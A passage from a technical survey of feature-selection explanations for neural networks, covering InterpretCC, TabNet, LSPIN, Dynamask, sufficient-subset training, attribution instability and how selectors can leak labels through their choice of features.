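Adding up values can lose information. Masoomi and colleagues prove that no relevant information need be lost if there is one more group than there are relevant features, but this guarantee is weak in practice. In Syn4, seven of the eleven features matter in at least some cases, so the guarantee would require eight groups for eleven features. Learned groups also have no names, so users have to work out what the features in each group have in common.

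### How many features remain

Feature gating kept about 10% of the 45 course features, or four to five per student. In the breast cancer data, it kept 39.7% of the 30 features, or about twelve per patient. In film review extracts averaging seven words, it kept 59.8% of the words, and this share varied widely between extracts.

These percentages are hard to compare because the inputs differ so much in length. Sixty percent of a seven-word extract is about four words, as short a list as the one for a student. Twelve measurements per patient are a lower percentage but much more to take in.

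The size of the penalty and the amount of data can matter more than the subject. In a separate experiment on the signal processing course, Swamy and colleagues counted the selected features under several penalties, starting from 97 inputs:

| Penalty | Features kept after 4 weeks | Features kept after 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 |
| Constant, 0.00001 | 8.5 | 37.6 |
| Constant, 0.0001 | 2.2 | 31.4 |
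| Gradually rising, on squared mask values | 13.3 | 21.5 |

With two more weeks of data, the lists became more than four times as long under each constant penalty and about 60% longer under the gradually rising penalty. Making the penalty ten times larger shortened the list by three quarters after four weeks, but by only about a sixth after six weeks. With the same design and settings, a teacher who got a two-item explanation in week 4 could get a thirty-item one in week 6. λ therefore has to be chosen again whenever the data change.

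### TabNet selects in several steps

InterpretCC selects features once and then predicts. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) spreads the selection over several steps, somewhat as a decision tree applies one test after another. At each step the network masks the input, processes what remains and uses part of the result to select features for the next step, without a separate selector network.

The mask at step i is

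M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h(a[i−1])),

where a[i−1] is information from the previous step, h is a small trained layer that gives each feature a score, and P[i−1] records how much earlier steps have used each feature. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the results add up to 1. The more common softmax function also produces weights that add up to 1, but it never gives a feature exactly zero. Sparsemax involves no random draws, so ordinary gradient descent works.

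The record P multiplies together a factor of γ − M[j] for every earlier step j. With γ = 1, a feature that received a weight of 0.7 at the first step has its score multiplied by 0.3 at the second. Suppose there are three features and h gives the same scores at both steps:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Softmax, for comparison | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
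| Mask at step 1 (sparsemax) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| P after step 1, with γ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Score × P | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.50 |
| Mask at step 2 (sparsemax) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |

The second step shifts attention to feature 2, and neither step uses feature 3. Arık and Pfister describe γ = 1 as allowing each feature in only one step, but in the example feature 1 is used again because it received only part of the first step's weight. A larger γ lets later steps reuse features more freely.

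Each step in TabNet sets the negative values in its output to zero and adds the result to a running total, which a final linear layer turns into a prediction. To explain a case, TabNet averages the masks of all the steps, giving more weight to steps that contributed more to the total. *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (2023) describes a variant that adds up the masks without weighting them, so a step that hardly affected the prediction counts as much as one that affected it strongly.

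This explanation is looser than a list of kept features. Each step may be sparse, but different steps can use different features, so the network may use many in total. The weights are also only a rough measure of importance, because each step processes its masked features non-linearly. The first mask depends on the entire input, so a feature can affect which others the network uses even if its own weight is zero at every step, although Arık and Pfister say such a feature should contribute nothing.

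Arık and Pfister tested TabNet on Syn1 to Syn6 and measured its predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Syn4, a network that used all eleven features scored 0.558, one given a fixed list of every feature that ever matters scored 0.774, and TabNet scored 0.776. Almost all of TabNet's improvement therefore came from removing features that are useless in every case. Choosing features case by case made the explanations shorter but raised the AUC by only 0.002.

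TabNet remains in use. *One scale to rule them all* (2026) adapts it to predict how many cells survive irradiation with protons or carbon ions. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025) uses it to classify genetic variants in prostate cancer from 56 features in eight clinical categories. It adds up the mask values within each category after the prediction, so a bad set of categories can make the summary misleading but can't make the prediction worse. InterpretCC's group routing instead applies the groups before the prediction, to determine which features each expert can use.

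### Noisy gates for small datasets

Biomedical tables often have few patients and many measurements, and large networks tend to memorise such data. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, designed LSPIN for this situation. It has a selector and a predictor that train together, and its gates use a simpler kind of noise than the Gumbel-softmax trick. For each feature, the selector outputs a number μ between −1 and 1, and the mask value is

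z = 0.5 + μ + ε, cut off at 0 and 1,

where ε is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and μ is 0.2. If ε is −0.4, z is 0.3 and the predictor receives 30% of the feature's value. If ε is 0.6, the sum is 1.3, so z is 1. If ε is −0.9, the sum is −0.2, so z is 0. The gate is at least partly open whenever ε is above −0.7, which happens 92% of the time. This probability changes smoothly with μ, so the program can calculate the expected number of open gates exactly and use it as the penalty.

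The noise also lets the model reselect features it has discarded. Even at μ = −1, the lowest possible value, the gate in this example opens in 16% of draws, and the predictor can then learn to use the feature if it helps. After training, the program removes the noise. Yang and colleagues report that most mask values end up at 0 or 1.

A second penalty makes the explanations stable. It increases when two similar patients have different masks, so a small difference between patients should not produce a completely different list of features. Doctors would usually want this, but the penalty discourages correct masks near a point where the relevant features change. In Syn4, cases with X11 = −0.1 and X11 = 0.1 may be almost identical but need different features.

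Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with ten cases from two groups:

- Group 1: y = −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃
- Group 2: y = −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅

No column records the group, but feature values differ clearly between groups, so a selector can infer the group from them. A single linear formula, −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅, then serves both groups, and only the mask changes. Setting x₄ and x₅ to zero gives the first equation, and setting x₁ and x₂ to zero gives the second. The explanation correctly identifies three features for each case, but it doesn't show how the selector inferred the group.

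On five larger synthetic datasets with non-linear rules, LSPIN's F1 scores (out of 100) for finding the right features ranged from 86 to 100. REAL-X scored between 71 and 85 on the four datasets where its training succeeded, and TabNet between 0.4 and 69. Yang and colleagues built these datasets to suit small samples and ran the competing methods themselves, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But TabNet's scores show that a network can have sparse masks and still select mostly the wrong features.

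### Selecting a formula

The two-group example suggests choosing a formula for each case instead. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues) combines several simple models, such as linear regressions or small decision trees, with an assignment module that picks one for each case. Two linear experts would fit the two groups exactly.

If the assignment module is also a simple model, the user can read the whole system as rules of the form "if this condition holds, use this equation". The rules would include how the system separates the groups, which LSPIN's explanation leaves out. If the assignment module is a neural network, the user can read the chosen equation but not why the module selected it.

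Training has to prevent one expert from taking all the cases. Ismail and colleagues add a penalty for each expert proportional to e^(−kU), where U is the expert's share of the cases. With k = 10, this factor is 1 for an unused expert, 0.37 for one with a tenth of the cases and 0.007 for one with half. The penalty therefore stays small even when the shares are very unequal, as long as no expert is idle. Another term rewards experts for giving different predictions. Once the experts are trained, the program freezes them and trains only the assignment module.

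For time series, the assignment module also receives each expert's recent errors, because an expert that did well on the last step will often do well on the next. A further penalty discourages switching between experts from step to step. Using past errors makes the assignment harder to explain in terms of the case itself, since the module chooses an expert partly for its recent accuracy.

A hierarchical version first routes each case to either a simple expert or a black box. On a retail dataset, it could route about 40% of cases to a simple expert without losing accuracy. The black box handled the rest, so those predictions came with no readable formula.

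An expert in this design normally reads every feature, so a linear expert for the course data would have a coefficient for each of the 180 weekly values. The user can see exactly how the model computed the prediction, including the direction and size of each feature's effect, which a mask doesn't show. But the explanation is short only if the experts are sparse.

### One mask for all weeks, or one for each

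InterpretCC applies the same mask at every time step. This requires 45 keep-or-drop decisions per student instead of 180, and each feature kept enters the predictor with all four weekly values. The explanation can show that quiz speed mattered, but not that it mattered only in week 3.

A designer could avoid this with group routing by making each week a group. The explanation would then identify weeks but not features. Giving each of the six pattern groups a separate version for every week would identify both, but would require 24 experts instead of six.

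In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) introduce Dynamask, a post-hoc method that explains a trained black box using a mask with a separate value for every feature at every time step. Dynamask searches for a new mask for each case and has no selector that could produce one in a single pass. The search hides as much of the input as it can while keeping the black box's output close to the original.

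To hide a value, Dynamask blends it with an average of the same feature at nearby times:

m · (actual value) + (1 − m) · (average).

Hide&Seek's blend has the same form but uses a random draw instead of the average. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) applies Dynamask to hospital records and uses the plain average of the preceding values.

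Replacing hidden readings with the average of earlier ones lets the mask detect changes but not steady levels. If a patient's blood pressure jumps from 120 to 180, hiding the jump replaces 180 with 120, so the mask will keep the jump if the black box relies on it. If the pressure has been 180 throughout, the average is also 180, and hiding the readings changes nothing. The search will then hide them all, even if the high pressure was the main reason for the prediction.

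*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) proposes learning the replacement values along with the mask. This could avoid the problem, because the replacement no longer has to resemble the feature's own history.

A separate number for every entry is also hard to read. A student's mask would have 180 values, and few teachers could tell whether 0.62 differs meaningfully from 0.58. *CGS-Mask* (2023) therefore restricts the mask to strips, which are runs of consecutive time steps with a value of 0 or 1. It finds them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate masks and keeps the best. This search works with binary values because it doesn't need a gradient.

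If quiz speed mattered mainly in the last two weeks, the three kinds of mask might look like this:

| Mask for quiz speed | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretCC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dynamask | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| CGS-Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dynamask and CGS-Mask produce more detailed masks than InterpretCC, but their masks support a weaker claim about which values the model used. InterpretCC's predictor never receives the values of the features that the mask hides, whereas Dynamask and CGS-Mask explain a black box that receives all 180 values. If Dynamask's mask assigns zero to a value from week 1, smoothing that value would hardly have changed the output, but the black box may still have used it.

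## What the guarantee of faithfulness covers

Designers of selector–predictor networks usually derive faithfulness from the architecture instead of measuring it. Swamy and colleagues call InterpretCC's faithfulness "guaranteed" and, in a comparison on synthetic data, score it as "always 100", with LIME and SHAP at 100 or less. InterpretCC's score comes from its design, not from an experiment. It holds if the mask removes every hidden value before the predictor runs and only the predictor computes the output. When InterpretCC names two aspects of a student's behaviour, the user can supposedly conclude that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction".

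The first premise holds for hard masks but not for soft ones. The second holds for feature gating but not quite for group routing, where the selector's weights multiply the experts' outputs. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.75 for the proactivity group and an expert's estimate of 0.8 gave an output of 0.60. If a change in the student's regularity raised that weight to 0.90, the output would be 0.72, even though no expert that takes regularity as an input contributed to it.

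Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. Changing a hidden feature can't alter the prediction while the mask stays the same, but it can alter the mask. For example, suppose a selector for Syn4 keeps X1 and X2 when X11 is negative, keeps X3 to X6 when X11 is positive, and never keeps X11 itself. When X1 = 2, X2 = −1.5 and X11 = −0.4, the explanation lists X1 and X2. If X11 rises to 0.7, the selector switches to X3 to X6, and a predictor that has learned which formula goes with which selection lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.82, even though it never receives X11.

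The guarantee covers only the second stage, in which the predictor uses no values outside the given mask. It doesn't ensure that the predictor relied on the kept values, because the mask itself can convey information. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) proves that a selector avoids such leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the selected values. A selector that reads the whole input need not meet that condition.

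### The black box in the first stage

Swamy and colleagues accept that their selector is a black box and say they designed it that way to keep explanations simple. They think users want to know which features the model used and how important they were. They consider it less useful to know why the model selected those features, because nobody can act on that directly. They add that InterpretCC could have an interpretable selector. A small decision tree, for example, would let a user read off the rule "if X11 is below 0, keep X1 and X2", though such a simple rule might select features less well on real data.

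Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that there is no explanation without an understanding of the selector. They construct a model that judges whether a review is positive. An ordinary black box first classifies the whole review. A second program then picks the three most positive words if the black box classified the review as positive, and the three most negative if it classified it as negative. A final classifier learns to reproduce the black box's classification from those three words. The explanations look sensible and the accuracy should match the black box's, but the black box determines every classification. A single network could learn to imitate the first two steps, and the whole model would then look like any other selector–predictor model.

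This shows that the architecture permits a hidden decision, not that trained models usually make one. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people can understand real selectors. They trained two models on film reviews and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among replacements that left the prediction unchanged, the selection changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. In the less stable model, which was also more accurate, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of a model's selections and tried to match further selections to the original or the altered sentence. They got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

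An unstable selection can still be faithful, since the predictor may really have used different words each time. But these results make it hard to claim that people understand the model as a whole. They also weaken the reply that only the first question matters. If InterpretCC selects quiz speed, a teacher will want to help the student with quizzes, which makes sense only if quiz speed drove the prediction. If the selector had in effect predicted failure from something else and then passed on quiz speed, help with quizzes would not address the problem. Swamy and colleagues concede that their explanations could mislead through unintended correlations, and they recommend using them to audit the model, with a person ready to intervene.

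### What people read into a selection

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the problem to the word "faithful". Researchers who work on text call a selection faithful if the selected words were provably the predictor's only input, but users assume more than that. Some take the selection as a summary, believing that the model condensed the text without a verdict in mind and then judged from the summary, which contained everything relevant. Others take it as evidence, believing that the model reached a verdict and then marked words that support it.

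The design does not guarantee that the selected words are evidence for an earlier verdict, or that they are a neutral summary of the text. If it works as intended, selection comes before prediction, so there is no earlier verdict for the words to support. But nothing prevents the selector from predicting the label first, and then the words are not a neutral summary either. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was only disappointed that it was so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews in its training data. Its selector was trained on human explanations, which discourages it from selecting that word, so it selects "disappointed" instead. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a user sees only an understandable mistake about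 the word "disappointed".

The word "disappointed" was sufficient only for a predictor that had trained with this selector. That predictor did reach its answer from the word, but on its own the word is weak evidence, since people also write "not disappointed". It becomes strong evidence if the selector passes it on only when the text also contains "Iran".

The guarantee covers only the predictor, which matters when someone wants to dispute a decision. Suppose a model classifies a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive and selects only the word "nice". A customer can't tell from this explanation whether the complaint about the price affected the result. The predictor received only "nice", but the selector read the whole review, so the complaint may have influenced which word it chose.

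Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting before selecting. The predictor first reads the full text and gives its answer. A selector then looks for a few words from which the same predictor gives the same answer, and the program verifies that it does. Because the answer comes first, the selector cannot influence it, so the selected words are evidence in the ordinary sense. However, the predictor has read the full text and may also have relied on other words. Zheng and colleagues prefer selecting before predicting. They object that the related procedure Jacovi and Goldberg use to contrast one class with another runs the model on sentences with missing words, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this risk by including randomly masked texts in training.

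### Sufficient reasons

Checking the answer with the other words blanked out tests only one replacement for them. A stronger guarantee is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever happens to the rest. In the notation of Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, a set S is a robust sufficient reason for a model f at the input x if

f(x_S; z_S̄) predicts the same class as f(x), for every allowed z.

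Here x_S̄ are the actual values of the features outside S, and z_S̄ are the values that replace them. There are two weaker versions. A baseline sufficient reason only has to hold for one fixed replacement, such as black pixels, and a probabilistic one has to hold with high probability for random replacements.

If f stands for the selector and predictor together, the robust version closes the gap in the by-construction argument, because it requires the predicted class to stay the same when hidden features change, even if the mask changes too. For an ideal model of the Syn4 case, X1 and X2 are not a sufficient reason, because changing X11 to 0.7 and X3 to 3 lowers the probability of label 1 from 0.95 to about 0.002. X1, X2 and X11 together are sufficient, since changing the other eight features has no effect.

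The guarantee covers only the predicted class, so the probability may change as long as the class stays the same. In practice, the hidden pixels are also usually allowed to take only values close to their original ones. If the network's prediction already withstands small changes to every pixel, no pixels need to be fixed to preserve it, and the smallest sufficient reason is empty.

As before, it is hard to find a small set among the 2^n subsets of n features. For the robust version, even checking one subset is hard, because it means ruling out every harmful combination of the other values. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest baseline sufficient reason for a neural network is NP-complete, so no method can do it quickly in all cases unless P = NP. The robust and probabilistic versions are at least as hard and probably harder. Approximation doesn't help much. For the baseline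 and probabilistic versions, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size for any ε above zero, and listing all the features already comes within a factor of n. These are worst-case results, so a heuristic may still do well on many inputs.

A more modest goal is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is dropped, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls "minimal". A program starts with all n features and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a verifier, software that can prove statements about a network's outputs, checks whether the remaining set is still sufficient. This takes n checks, each of them NP-hard, and the result depends on the order in which the features are tried.

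The order in which a program lets features vary can change the size of its explanation. Suppose an additive model gives a score of 2.0 and predicts "yes" for any score of at least zero. Letting features A, B, C and D vary could lower the score by at most 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. A program that lets A vary first can then let only D vary, because adding B or C could lower the score by more than 2.0 in total. It returns B and C, and neither can be removed. But letting B, C and D vary could lower the score by at most 1.8, so A alone is sufficient.

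In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this observation to find a provably smallest sufficient reason. They bound each feature's largest possible drop separately, sort the features by it, and find the cut-off by binary search. After the sorting, the number of checks grows with the logarithm of n. The method requires the features' contributions to be summed, so it does not carry over to ordinary networks.

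### Training a network to give sufficient reasons

For ordinary networks, Bassan and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make the sufficient reason part of the network's output. They call the method sufficient subset training, or SST. The network has two outputs that share their hidden layers: a prediction h₁(x) and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, h₂(x). Features with a number of at least 0.5 form the set S. During training, every input passes through the network twice:

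1. The network reads the full input and outputs its prediction and S.
2. The program keeps the values in S, replaces the others, and runs the result through the network again.

The loss has three terms:

loss = prediction error + λ × disagreement between the two passes + ξ × sum of the numbers in h₂.

The second term is small when the second pass gives a high probability to the class predicted in the first. The third term keeps S small. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned only ξ. Depending on the kind of sufficiency they want, they replace the hidden values with a fixed baseline, a random draw or, for the robust version, the result of an adversarial attack, which repeatedly nudges those values in the direction most likely to change the prediction.

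Unlike InterpretCC, the network bases its official prediction on the full input and uses the second pass only to support the explanation. This order is therefore closer to the one Jacovi and Goldberg propose than to selecting features first, although the network produces the prediction and the selection together.

Bassan and colleagues compared robust SST with three post-hoc methods applied to networks with standard training. Anchors and SIS search for sufficient subsets by testing altered inputs, and gradient search optimises a mask for each image. In each cell, the first figure is the average share of the input the method kept, and the second is the share of test images for which the kept set remained sufficient when hidden values could change by up to 0.12.

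| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.2% / 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% / 97.6% | 60.7% / 92.4% | 79.0% / 90.9% |
| SST | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.5% / 80.9% |

SST's clearest advantage is speed. On ImageNet it produced an explanation in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the other methods took between two and four and a half minutes. Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual because of the second pass. Accuracy rose by 0.15% on MNIST and fell by 2% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet.

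On film reviews, with hidden words replaced by a blank token, SST kept 29% of the text and the prediction stayed the same in 98% of cases. Anchors kept 1% of the text, and the prediction stayed the same in 40% of cases. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, SST kept 39% of the text and preserved the prediction in 96% of cases, while SIS kept 13% and preserved it in 49%. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on both tasks.

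These figures are success rates, not guarantees. SST's set was not sufficient for about one ImageNet photograph in five. A set passed the test if an attack failed to find a harmful change, which doesn't prove that none exists.

It is also unclear what a trained sufficient reason reveals. In the MNIST experiment with random replacements, SST kept 0.65% of the image, about five pixels, and the prediction held 99% of the time. Five pixels can hardly show the shape of a digit, so the network may have learned a convention in which a few pixels stand for each digit. Nothing in ordinary training would encourage a network to learn such a convention.

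Training can make a set sufficient by teaching the predictor to work with it. With black pixels as replacements and ξ close to zero, the sets settled at half the image. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights, which picked an arbitrary half that hardly changed during training. That half was probably sufficient, but not because the network had selected it for its importance.

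### When two features carry the same information

Even a fully faithful selection may not be the only one. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, as columns A and B. Three networks predict "yes" when their score is above zero, and the scores are A, B and (A + B)/2. Since A and B are always equal, the networks agree on every real case.

When A = B = 1 and the columns may vary freely, the smallest robust sufficient reason is A for the first network and B for the second. The third needs both, because its score is −1 when A is 1 and B is −3. No real case has different values in the two columns, so free variation describes how a network would respond to impossible inputs. If replacements must follow the data, fixing A also fixes B, and either column alone is sufficient for all three networks. Realistic variation therefore cannot reveal which column a network reads.

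When features A and B carry the same information, a selector with a sparsity penalty will normally keep only one of them, and chance in training may decide which. It may also keep A for one person and B for another, and a reader could easily conclude that different things mattered for the two people. For the first person, it would be true that the predictor received A and not B, but misleading to say that A mattered and B did not, because B would have done just as well.

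In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study the related problem of ranking features by importance. They prove that a ranking cannot always be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the importance scores of the model it explains, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and complete if it has no ties. Suppose feature A scores higher than feature B after one training run and lower after another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first for the second model, where B scores higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

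The proof is short because the premise is strong. Caraker and colleagues support it with a symmetry argument. If A and B are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged.

The theorem concerns overall rankings of features, but the same argument applies to a mask for a single case that keeps A and hides B. Such a mask ranks A above B, even though it leaves most pairs of features tied. If the retrained selector keeps B instead, no fixed statement about which of the two the model used can be true of both versions. Caraker and colleagues point out that the LASSO is an extreme case because it keeps only one of several correlated features. Even a better explanation method must therefore give up one of the three properties.

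Their experiments show that the problem is common, but they used SHAP values and similar scores, so they don't show how often a selector would switch. Across 20 neural networks trained on the 30 breast cancer features, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Recomputing SHAP for one fixed network produced such changes in only 11% of pairs, so most of the instability came from retraining. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 equivalent models the lender used.

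Correlated features make the order unstable only if they are also about equally important. On real data from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important, and the order never became unstable.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-equal features as tied. The average is stable but describes no single model, which is a drawback for a lender who has to explain a decision made by the model in use. Reporting ties is easier to adopt. A selector's explanation could name the kept feature and any hidden one that would have worked equally well, so a rejected applicant would read "your March or April bill" instead of "your March bill".

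## How the choice of features can give away the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and let it keep one pixel of each image. It classified 96.0% of 10,000 new images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel cannot explain this accuracy. If every pixel were black or white, a predictor that always received the same pixel could give only two different answers, so it would be right on at most about a fifth of the images.

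The extra information came from the pixel's position. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit and then keep, say, one particular pixel for every 3 and a different one for every 7. The predictor only has to learn which position goes with which digit. If a mask keeps at most one of 784 pixels, there are 785 possible masks, including the one that keeps nothing, and only ten are needed to identify the digit.

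Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to keep a certain pixel slightly more often for sevens than for other digits. The predictor can then lower its error by giving "seven" a higher probability whenever it receives that pixel. Once it does, the selector can lower the error further by keeping that pixel for every seven and no other digit. The loss rewards both changes because it measures only the prediction error and the number of kept features, not whether the kept values are informative.

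The usual way of choosing the number of features also favours leakage. Jethani and colleagues required accuracy within 5% of the full network's, which a model that leaks can reach with very few features. For L2X, they tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels, and this rule picked 1 pixel.

A code like this works only if the predictor can distinguish kept features from hidden ones. The predictor always can if a special token replaces the hidden features. Replacing them with zero works almost as well for measurements like those in Syn4, because a kept value is almost never exactly zero. But in an image that stores black as zero, a kept black pixel looks the same as a hidden one, so only brighter pixels can carry the code.

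### How few features a code needs

Jethani and colleagues prove that the problem also affects methods other than L2X. Their first lemma covers tasks in which the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. In such tasks, if the penalty rises with every kept feature, the optimal jointly trained selector keeps at most one feature per case.

The proof counts masks. With D features, the number of masks that keep at most n of them is

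C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n),

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. A code needs at least one mask for each class. For n = 1 the sum is D + 1, so a single feature is enough. A solution that keeps more features can't predict any better and has a larger penalty, so it can't be the best. The number of available masks grows very quickly:

| | At most 1 feature | At most 2 | At most 3 |
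|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 (11 features) | 12 | 67 | 232 |
| Course data (45 features) | 46 | 1,036 | 15,226 |
| Digits (784 pixels) | 785 | 307,721 | about 80 million |

The selector can also signal one label by keeping no features, so the average number kept can be below one. It can be 0.9 pixels for ten equally common digits, and half a feature for two equally common labels. Jethani and colleagues saw signs of this encoding in BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X built for comparison, which kept only a few pixels or none for 1s and 7s.

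Most real labels are uncertain, and another of their lemmas covers this case by letting each mask stand for a probability instead of a class. A code needs 101 masks to convey a student's probability of failing to the nearest percent. With the 45 course features, none of these masks has to keep more than two features. In Syn4, where a correct explanation needs three or five features, masks that keep at most three could convey the probability to the nearest half percent.

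This lemma shows that such codes exist, but not that training will produce them. INVASE evidently did not learn one on Syn4, because only 4% of the features it selected were irrelevant, and an arbitrary code would have used many irrelevant features.

Leakage can also occur without a mask. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network that outputs a separate linear model for each case could encode its prediction in the coefficients. If one feature were 1 in every case, its coefficient could be the prediction itself. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have coefficients of this kind, although the penalty that keeps them nearly constant among similar inputs should limit the problem.

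### Why switch features disappear

A single arbitrary pixel looks suspicious, but leakage is much harder to notice when all the selected features are relevant and only one relevant feature is missing. The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues covers this case for data like Syn4, where a switch feature decides which formula applies and each formula uses a different set of features.

The proof compares two selectors. In Syn4, the first keeps X11 and the features in the relevant formula, which is three or five features, with an average of four. The second keeps only the features in the formula, which is two or four, with an average of three. Both give the same prediction error, because the set of selected features reveals the sign of X11. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for the first selector and 0.3 for the second, so joint training favours the second, which never keeps X11.

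For the patients with chest pain, such a model would list heart images for some and a chest X-ray for others, but never troponin, the blood test that determined which of the two was worth looking at.

Jethani and colleagues measured how often four methods kept X11, which is relevant in every case:

| | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Syn5 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
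| Syn6 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

The last two columns are the most informative to compare because BASE-X and REAL-X use the same gradient method and the same kind of penalty, but only BASE-X trains its selector and predictor together. Omitting X11 did not make the predictions worse. On Syn4, INVASE's AUC was 0.803 and REAL-X's was 0.782.

According to the lemma, the jointly trained methods should never keep X11. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher figures to incomplete training. L2X fixes the number of selected features instead of using a penalty, so it gains nothing by selecting fewer. In Syn6 both formulas use four features, but L2X had to select five, which left room for X11 and probably explains why L2X kept it most often there.

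### How often a switch feature can be missed

The second lemma requires each formula to use different features. Ellinson and colleagues proved in 2026 that leakage can also occur without this condition. Suppose U is X1 · X2 when X11 is negative and −X1 · X2 when it is positive. Both formulas use X1 and X2, so keeping only those two does not reveal which formula applies. But the selector can keep X11 when it is negative and hide it when it is positive. The predictor then learns that X11 is positive whenever it is hidden.

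Their theorem covers any feature whose range divides into branches, provided that the label depends on the feature only through its branch. The proof modifies a correct selector so that it no longer selects the feature in one branch. The prediction error stays the same, and the penalty falls by λ times the probability of that branch. This works for any branch, so the selector can miss a switch feature at least as often as the feature's most probable branch occurs. In Syn4 to Syn6, X11 is negative in half of all cases, so the bound is 50%.

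The bound is higher if the branches are unequal. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. If 80% of days were warm, the explanations could omit the temperature on 80% of days without losing accuracy.

The theorem also covers numerical predictions and features that affect the label directly. If a stall sells ice cream exactly when the temperature is at least 25°C, a selector can keep the temperature on hot days and nothing on cooler ones.

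The bound describes what leakage can achieve, and a particular trained model may behave differently. Ellinson and colleagues note that training may not find the code, and that other codes may hide the feature even more often. The second lemma of Jethani and colleagues already shows that in Syn4 to Syn6 a selector can omit X11 in every case without making the predictions worse.

In the experiments of Ellinson and colleagues, INVASE kept X11 in about 51% of cases, and L2X kept it in about 58%. A selector that kept X11 at random could give similar figures, so these alone don't show that the models had learned the code in the theorem. INVASE's true positive rates are better evidence. Hiding X11 at random in half of all cases would give a rate of about 87% on both Syn4 and Syn5. Hiding it in only one branch would give 90% if that branch has five relevant features and 83% if it has three. The measured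 rates were 90% on Syn4 and 83% on Syn5, which suggests that INVASE usually kept X11 in one branch and hid it in the other.

X11 was also almost the only relevant feature INVASE missed. When Ellinson and colleagues counted X11 as always selected, the true positive rate rose to at least 99.8% on all three datasets.

INVASE could have reduced its penalty further by hiding X11 in both branches, but training may not have been able to reach that solution easily. Once the predictor treats a hidden X11 as positive, hiding a negative X11 makes it use the wrong formula. The error would then rise until the predictor learned to identify the branch from the other selected features.

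### Two fair bits

The examples so far show leakage without defining it. Oosterhuis and colleagues give formal definitions and illustrate them with an example small enough to work out by hand. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label y is their sum, so nobody can be sure of it without knowing both. The selector nevertheless keeps at most one:

| x₁ | x₂ | Kept | What the predictor receives | y |
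|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
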